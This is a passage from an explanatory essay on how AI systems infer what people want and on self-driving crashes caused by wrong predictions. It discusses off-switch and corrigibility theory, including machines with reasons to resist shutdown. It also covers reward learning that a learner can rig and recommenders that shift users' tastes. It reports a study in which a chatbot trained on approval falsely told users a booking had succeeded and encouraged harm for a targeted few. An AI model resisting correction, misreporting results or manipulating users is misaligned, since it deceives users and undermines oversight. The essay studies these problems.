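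Agreement is also weak evidence when a guess is pleasant to hear. Several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they found them validating. Sapkota and colleagues connect this with the Barnum effect, the tendency to take vague personality descriptions as uniquely about oneself. Mixing in strivings inferred for other participants would be a good check. If people accepted those nearly as often, the 80% would be very weak evidence that the inferences were accurate.

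Tempo may also have inferred participants' goals from a week in which they were more focused than usual. One participant worked harder because the system was monitoring them, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's description of a person is accurate, separately from whether the person likes it. Participants make 20 choices, each between two films or two answers to a dilemma. After each choice, they see a statement a model has inferred about them, such as "You value Tradition Adherence", and can keep or remove it. At the end, they choose between two models' summaries of their preferences. They also judge each model's prediction for a new pair on which the models disagree, so a model that wins the first comparison with a flattering summary could still lose the second.

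### Compared with inverse reinforcement learning

The main advantage of language models is the broad knowledge about people they gain from training. From a wedding invitation, GUM inferred that its user might need to rent a suit. An IRL system could make that inference only if its designers had included weddings and formal clothes among its features. Given a message from the owner's father saying that he was coming to stay and felt the cold, a language model could also explain the warm evenings in the earlier example, even if its designers had never considered guests.

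This knowledge doesn't remove the limits on what behaviour can reveal. When two explanations fit equally well, the model will probably favour the one that was more common in its training. That is sensible for most people, but the system could keep making the same mistake about someone unusual, however long it watched.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses explicit assumptions about how people act on what they want. Skalse and Abate could prove what happens when the discount factor is slightly wrong because it is a number in a formula. A language model's assumptions about this are spread across billions of parameters and may change with the wording of the prompt. Researchers can test the model's inferences one at a time, but they can't derive in advance which kinds of people it will misread.

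*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) brings back some of the structure. For each action on a website, its language model reconstructs what the user saw and what else they could have chosen. It writes several competing explanations, and later picks the combination that best fits the whole session. Considering the alternatives could prevent mistakes like the one about the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts. But the model still judges the fit itself, without using a formula to calculate how likely each action would be under each explanation.

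Users can check some of this reasoning. In the Tempo study, 93% of participants found the system transparent enough when they could trace a striving back through activities and actions, compared with 43% when they had only the screenshots. Tracing helped them find mistakes such as the misread paperwork, but they can't tell from the trace whether the system would have drawn the same conclusion about anyone else with the same messages on their screen.

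## Acting on an inferred goal: correction by people and influence on them

A wrong guess about what someone wants does little harm until a system acts on it. The error can then grow, because the system looks for the plan that scores best by its own estimates. Suppose it compares ten plans that are all worth 0 to the user, and each estimate is independently either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. A plan picked at random would have an average error of zero. But the system picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it will overrate that plan unless all ten estimates are too low, which has a probability of about one in 1,000.

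When a system acts on a goal it has inferred, it also changes the evidence it learns from. If a house heats itself to 22 degrees, its owner has fewer occasions to choose a temperature. The owner may also adapt to the house, as Mozer did by keeping more regular hours. A safe system would therefore have to let people correct it, and gain nothing by changing the people it learns from.

### Sharing one reward

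A robot that watches someone in the morning could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't then try to get coffee for itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem with a model now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

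Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person can gain by teaching. In the paper's example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. The robot would then infer that the person mainly wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

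Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this case to prove that acting like an expert working alone isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects expert behaviour. They also simulated people with 500 different reward functions moving around a grid. The robot's regret was lower when these people chose informative routes than when they collected as much reward as possible. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar advantage in a simulated cooking task. But simulated people can know exactly how the robot learns. In the tile experiment with real people, a robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than one that didn't, even when participants were trying to teach.

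### The off-switch calculation

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this model to a machine that a person can switch off. The machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The outcome has a value of 0 if the machine is switched off, whether by itself or by the person.

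Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine waits, a person who judges correctly will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The machine therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, even if it has no rule requiring this.

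The gain comes from what the person knows. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the machine off, waiting would be worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

If the person can make mistakes, whether waiting helps depends on whether the person or the machine is more reliable. Let p be the probability the machine gives to the plan being good, and q the probability that the person judges it correctly. Acting is then worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1). For a plan that looks good on balance, the machine gains by waiting only if q is greater than p.

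| Machine's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is right 90% of the time | Ask someone who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Sometimes the machine should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach. But the same calculation applies when the machine's confidence is misplaced. In the earlier thermostat example, ten evenings with a guest produced odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of a false conclusion. With equal stakes, a machine that confident would expect to gain by asking the owner only if the owner made fewer than one mistake in 22,000 decisions.

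Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which the paper represents with the Boltzmann formula. If the machine's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²,

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the plan's value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, but only if the person's decisions depend on whether the plan is good.

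Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this, the machine became less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more plans to choose from. They also note that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information in this game. A machine with another source might disable the switch, get the information it needed from that source and then decide for itself.

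*Human Control* (2023) proves a related result under four conditions. For example, the machine must know everything the person has observed, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions would be hard to meet in emergencies, when people would mostly use a shutdown switch.

### When the truth isn't among the hypotheses

Suppose a plan is worth −10, but the machine considers only the possibilities that it is worth 10 or 4. Both values are positive, so by the machine's calculation, asking the person can't improve its decision, and would make it worse if the person might make a mistake. When the person reaches for the switch, the machine can only conclude that the person is wrong.

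A machine that always obeyed wouldn't have this problem, but it would carry out every mistaken order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off in a model where a person gives an order at each step and a robot decides whether to follow it. The robot treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants. The researchers prove that with a correct model of the person, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person's orders are sometimes wrong. Over time, it comes to follow only the orders that serve the person best.

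This changes if the robot's model leaves something out. Suppose a robot can set a lamp to dim, medium or bright, and its reward function has a single weight, for brightness. Bright is best if the weight is positive and dim is best if it is negative, so medium is never best and the robot will not follow an order for it. The person may want medium because they like light but dislike glare, and the robot doesn't represent glare.

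In simulations where the person cared about ten features, robots whose models left out some of them obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few, much as Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming too many options.

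They also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one by its own reasoning. If it would have rejected more than a few, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

### A sign error

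The safeguard fails if the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that treats two such actions as the same. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the check and then carries out the bad action each time, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which case applies and gives the machine an order. But one machine in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 54 when it is really worth −50.

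The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5% of games the person loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The person gains at most 2 in each of the other 95%, so they lose on average whatever they do. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the machine would get 0 for shutting down and estimates that it would get 54 for the risky action.

If engineers instead program the machine to shut down on command, whatever its own estimates, the person can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys. The game is then worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can avoid the place where the command works, it will, and the losses return.

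Adjusting the reward doesn't reliably fix this. A large reward for shutting down makes the working machines shut down too, so they do nothing useful. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the machine would have expected if it had carried on. This works if avoiding the button has some downside for the machine, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

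Carey chose the error rate and the payoffs, so the example doesn't show how often such failures would happen. But it does show a serious weakness in the off-switch argument. The theorem assumes that the machine reasons correctly, and people most need the switch when it doesn't. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that still works when the rest of the system is faulty.

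*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function meets five requirements for accepting correction in every environment where a machine can shut down or can tamper with its own rewards. It instead proposes ranking several reward functions so that safety takes strict priority over the task.

### Russell's case for uncertainty

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the papers on assistance games, the off switch and obedience, has argued that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody gives it a survival instinct, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the three principles that replace the fixed objective in assistance games: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human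 preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Some critics object that the machine treats a shutdown command as evidence about what people want rather than an order it must obey. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this is desirable. It is useful if the machine ignores a toddler who presses the button, but dangerous if it ignores an engineer who presses it because the machine has a sign error. As the machine learns, it also becomes less uncertain about what people want and gains less from asking them. This is harmless if it is learning the right goal, but makes it harder to correct if it is learning the wrong one.

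*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If someone's values have no common scale, as Tan and colleagues also suggest, there is no true function for the machine to find. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* argues for allowing both incomplete preferences, where a person ranks neither of two options above the other, and values that no amount of something else can outweigh.

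### Learning that the learner can steer

A machine that learns a goal while pursuing it may be able to influence which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become whatever a parent recommends. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If banking brings rewards more easily, the child does best by asking the mother, and so chooses its own goal while appearing to learn it.

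Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions can change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not alter. Some processes are neither riggable nor uninfluenceable. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program should try to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process isn't riggable. But the program can still influence its reward function, and it reverses its goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

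The career example was tested in a small simulated grid. Collecting money is worth 10 to a banker, collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A learner that hasn't asked either parent uses the average of the two reward functions. The mother's answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner, by its own estimate | Ordinary learner, true result | Uninfluenceable learner |
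|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoids asking, because the money counts for half of 10 until it asks and would count for nothing afterwards. The learner could predict the answer, but under its rules the goal changes only when it receives one. In the first row, the same rule makes it walk to the mother for an answer it could have predicted.

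The uninfluenceable learner uses the answer it would have received if it had followed a fixed plan of going to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling a machine to pursue the goal its owner would have written down if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine can still forge a note, but a forged note is not evidence of what the owner would have written. It is difficult to work out what would have happened, and to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine.

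Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This seems to conflict with the aim of keeping machines open to correction. An assistance game avoids the conflict in theory because it treats the person's reward function as a fixed fact that the machine can discover but not change, even though real preferences do change.

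### Changing what people like

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect a feed to provide. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement with the next item and another to maximise engagement over a longer period. Because they had designed the simulated users, they could also score the recommendations by each user's initial tastes and by the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed.

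| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, all three scores count | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The recommender had shifted users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy and made their choices more predictable.

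Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting people's tastes would benefit the recommender, so it doesn't measure how much real feeds shift tastes. They also showed that a platform might detect the problem without direct access to people's preferences. A model trained only on the simulated users' choices estimated the scores imperfectly, but it still rated the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. This required a roughly correct assumption about how tastes lead to choices.

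It is also unclear which preferences should count when a system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one a system shows him is worth −100 to him, but it makes him a believer, so each later one is worth 100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, three conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the total rises with each one after that.

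The paper proves a general version for a person who can change once and not change back. If the changed person would provide a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. Short-term planning isn't safe either, because a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes people trust its recommendations less later.

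Using Bob's starting preferences would protect him if he began as a sceptic. If he began as a believer, the system would keep him one, even if he started to have doubts. Using his final preferences would let the system change him however it liked, as long as he approved afterwards. A more cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to having no system, which here means doing nothing.

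Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful. Their small, invented examples prove that a rule can fail, but don't show how often it would. They also note that the influence can seem welcome if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. If the system offered piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, we might call it a good teacher. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, someone has to make a normative assumption about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

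### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to influence the people who rate it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and politics.

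Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the tool failed, and users gave the model bad ratings when it admitted this. Users couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement.

The researchers then changed the simulated users in these conversations so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and to encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The ratings rewarded this form of personalisation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, because they don't include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

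Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful stopped the false claims of success in the booking task. But the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

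Simulated users may reward things that real people would not, and Williams and colleagues call their own setup for advice on risky actions unrealistic. They point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that used human evaluators and found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The models in both studies are now old. They behaved this way because some users reward bad answers. A more capable model could exploit this more effectively, but developers could also use better models to filter the data.

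*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models for warmth raised the odds of a wrong answer by about 39% on ordinary questions and about 73% when the user had stated a belief. The training didn't use ratings from users, but the result shows that a manner people may like can make answers less accurate.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt, so training on approval can't be the only cause of flattery. But every version with further training abandoned answers when a user objected, which the text-prediction models rarely did. The further training includes both example answers and people's preferences, so comparing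 models before and after it doesn't by itself show which is responsible.

When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a machine defers because the person's judgement is likely to be better than its own. A model that gives way regardless of its confidence isn't weighing its judgement against the user's, and a mistaken user can easily get it to abandon a correct answer.

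There is much less evidence from everyday use. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice. Their 2024 paper describes clickbait and flattering chatbots as documented problems that fit the theory, but other causes could also produce them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users write about flattery in online discussions. Many users considered flattery a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, and some had stopped chatting with the system and used it only for practical tasks. A study of complaints will miss people who never noticed the flattery, and they may be the ones it influences most.

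## Accident reports: road vehicles that misread what others would do

Self-driving vehicles predict where the people and vehicles around them will be over the next few seconds. These predictions depend on guesses about intention, but either can be wrong when the other is right. A car may correctly infer that a cyclist means to turn left but be wrong about when. It may also correctly predict that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, but infer that they are waiting for a bus when they are waiting for a gap in the traffic.

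The software has to classify each object it detects, keep a history of its positions, assign it a goal such as following its lane, and predict its motion from that goal. Accident reports and recall filings often show which of these steps failed.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the vehicle's data.

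Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of its category. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Objects in the category "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
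|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

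The woman's actual movement was much simpler. When the sensors first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central reservation. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, which, judging by the road's dimensions, began about 20 feet from that kerb. She was walking at roughly 6 feet per second. At that speed, she would be about 43 feet from the kerb when the SUV arrived, well inside the SUV's lane, which ran from about 33 to 47 feet.

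Two of the woman's positions were enough to predict the collision almost four seconds ahead, but the software had discarded the first. At that moment, its record of her movement covered only 0.3 seconds, in which she had walked less than two feet. The software combined this record with the usual goal of a vehicle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even that might not have been enough to predict that she would cross. It gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, so it left out the possibility that they meant to cross elsewhere. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian for long enough.

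Uber knew that people crossed roads in such places. Its training prepared test-vehicle operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs prohibited crossing there. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the software still had no goal it could assign to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. More experience doesn't help a system whose possible explanations leave out the true one.

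### The other causes

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it worried about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

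The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The Board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that comes from monitoring a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

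Uber had also removed safeguards that might have compensated for a wrong prediction. About five months earlier, it had stopped sending a second operator in each vehicle. It had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving tests, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

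The Board included the wrong prediction in its findings, as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and managed, but not in its statement of probable cause. This seems right for an experimental system, which will inevitably misread some people. But we can't tell from the death how dangerous the prediction error was by itself, because several other safeguards also had to fail.

Some of Uber's fixes covered more kinds of error than others. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its category changes, which should help with anything it has trouble identifying. Uber also added crossing away from a crosswalk to the possible goals of a pedestrian, which doesn't help with other goals missing from the list. The changes to braking were the most general, because they help even when the software has misunderstood what someone is doing. The software no longer waits a second before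 braking, it brakes hard even if it can only soften a collision, and Volvo's system stays on.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and stopped in time. This shows that the repairs work for the case that prompted them. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it used a one-mile loop and drove at no more than 25 mph, so those tests provided little evidence of how the software would perform at the speed the car was travelling in the original crash.

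### Two collisions with the same pickup

Companies that find a safety defect in their vehicles report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. For the robotaxis described below, a "recall" meant a software update. The companies write these reports themselves, so the reports are less independent than an NTSB investigation.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost wheels pointed to one side, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was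 hurt.

The software mispredicted how the towed pickup would move. According to Waymo, this may happen when a towed vehicle stays at an angle and doesn't track behind the vehicle towing it. The pickup had no driver choosing where it went, so its path depended on the tow truck driver's intention and the mechanics of the tow. Correctly predicting that the tow truck would continue straight would not have been enough to predict the pickup's path. Waymo doesn't explain what path its software predicted.

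Waymo calls such encounters "exceptionally rare" but gives no rate. The second collision suggests that the error was systematic. Software can misread a very rare situation nearly every time it occurs, and vehicles that share the software will then make the same mistake. If a human driver misjudged the pickup, that would be little evidence that the next driver would too.

Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. Its filing limits the fault to predictions about a vehicle towed at a persistent angle, and doesn't describe how the new software differs. The update may have improved predictions for all kinds of linked vehicles or only for this arrangement.

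### A bus with its front out of sight

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in San Francisco ahead of a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software first detected both sections, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. When the bus slowed down, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section with it, so the robotaxi braked too late.

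The Cruise robotaxi hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. CBS News' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023) reports that Cruise said nobody was hurt. The car mispredicted the bus's motion because its software relied on an outdated estimate of the front section, even though it could detect the rear section slowing down. Uber's software had also misused past observations, by discarding positions that it needed.

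A vehicle needs to keep track of hidden objects, such as a child who has just walked behind a van, so ignoring them would not have been a good solution. Its estimate of where a hidden object is needs to become less certain as time passes, and to change when something connected to that object changes speed.

Cruise updated its 300 vehicles two days later and stated that the scenario would not recur. That statement covers only the case where the software sees both sections of the bus and loses sight of the front one, and the bus slows down nearby within a few seconds. The filing doesn't show whether the repair also covers similar cases, such as a lorry that hides its own cab. Cruise traced the fault to an earlier software update, released in January of the same year.

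### Turning, yielding and braking for nothing

An earlier Cruise collision is a clearer example of a system misjudging another driver's goal. In June 2022, a robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic when a car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) reports that the software predicted the car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard to avoid it. The car went straight and hit the side of the stationary robotaxi.

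Cruise argues that the lane made a right turn a reasonable prediction, and the police considered the other driver most at fault. But the other car's speed was evidence against a turn. Taking a bend with a 15-metre radius at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², which is more than twice the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to slow down a lot before turning. Someone who is already speeding is also less likely to obey a lane marking.

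Cruise suspended such left turns and then released an update that, among other changes, improved prediction "in various ways". This change sounds more general than the bus repair, but the evidence Cruise offers is that the new software would have avoided this collision.

The most recent filing here that clearly attributes a crash to a wrong prediction concerns Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, a car edged out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the car would continue, so it slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided. Nobody was hurt.

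A driver who creeps forward may intend to pull out or may only want a better view of the road, and the movement looks almost the same until the car either stops or goes. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes a crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that another car would enter the lane. The system therefore misjudged the driver's goal, and its confidence made the error worse. A vehicle that gave each goal a substantial probability could choose a plan that was safe in both cases, such as braking early, while one that was nearly certain the other car would pull out could choose a plan that worked only if that car kept moving.

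Zoox concluded from simulation that the problem arose only above 40 mph, kept its driverless vehicles off faster roads for a few days, and then updated all 270 vehicles. The filing describes the fault in terms of one kind of encounter and doesn't explain what the update changed, so it is unclear whether Zoox made the software less confident in general.

A vehicle that expected the worst from everyone would cause other collisions. Zoox reported that in April 2024, one of its test vehicles in San Francisco wrongly anticipated a collision with a motorcycle coming up from behind. The vehicle braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of it. Uber's one-second delay was meant to avoid this type of error.

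### Collisions without a rate

These cases were recorded because they ended in a collision. A vehicle that misreads a pedestrian but corrects itself in time produces no accident report, so counting the reports can't show how often the software misreads people, or whether one company's software does so more often than another's.

Cruise's filing on the left turn is unusual because it gives a total for comparison, reporting one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 22,000 to one in five million. The figure also counts collisions rather than wrong guesses, and most of those turns presumably didn't involve a speeding car in a right-turn lane.

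Some collisions do not involve a misread intention. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica struck a child, who reported minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The NTSB opened an investigation into the probable cause. If the SUV hid the child from the sensors until the last moment, the software may have had no behaviour to interpret.

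Filings can also be too vague to show which step failed. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) followed 21 incidents that led NHTSA to investigate the company's self-driving software. It attributes unsafe lane changes to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The software may have misjudged what drivers in the next lane would do, or predicted this correctly but chosen a bad manoeuvre. Avride's repair restricts lane changes when the software detects a possible conflict, which could help in either case.

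Companies' statements that they have fixed a fault also need checking on the road. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, describes robotaxis that kept passing stopped school buses after a recall meant to prevent it. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said its corrected software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The robotaxis failed to follow a traffic rule, and the reports don't attribute this to a wrong prediction.
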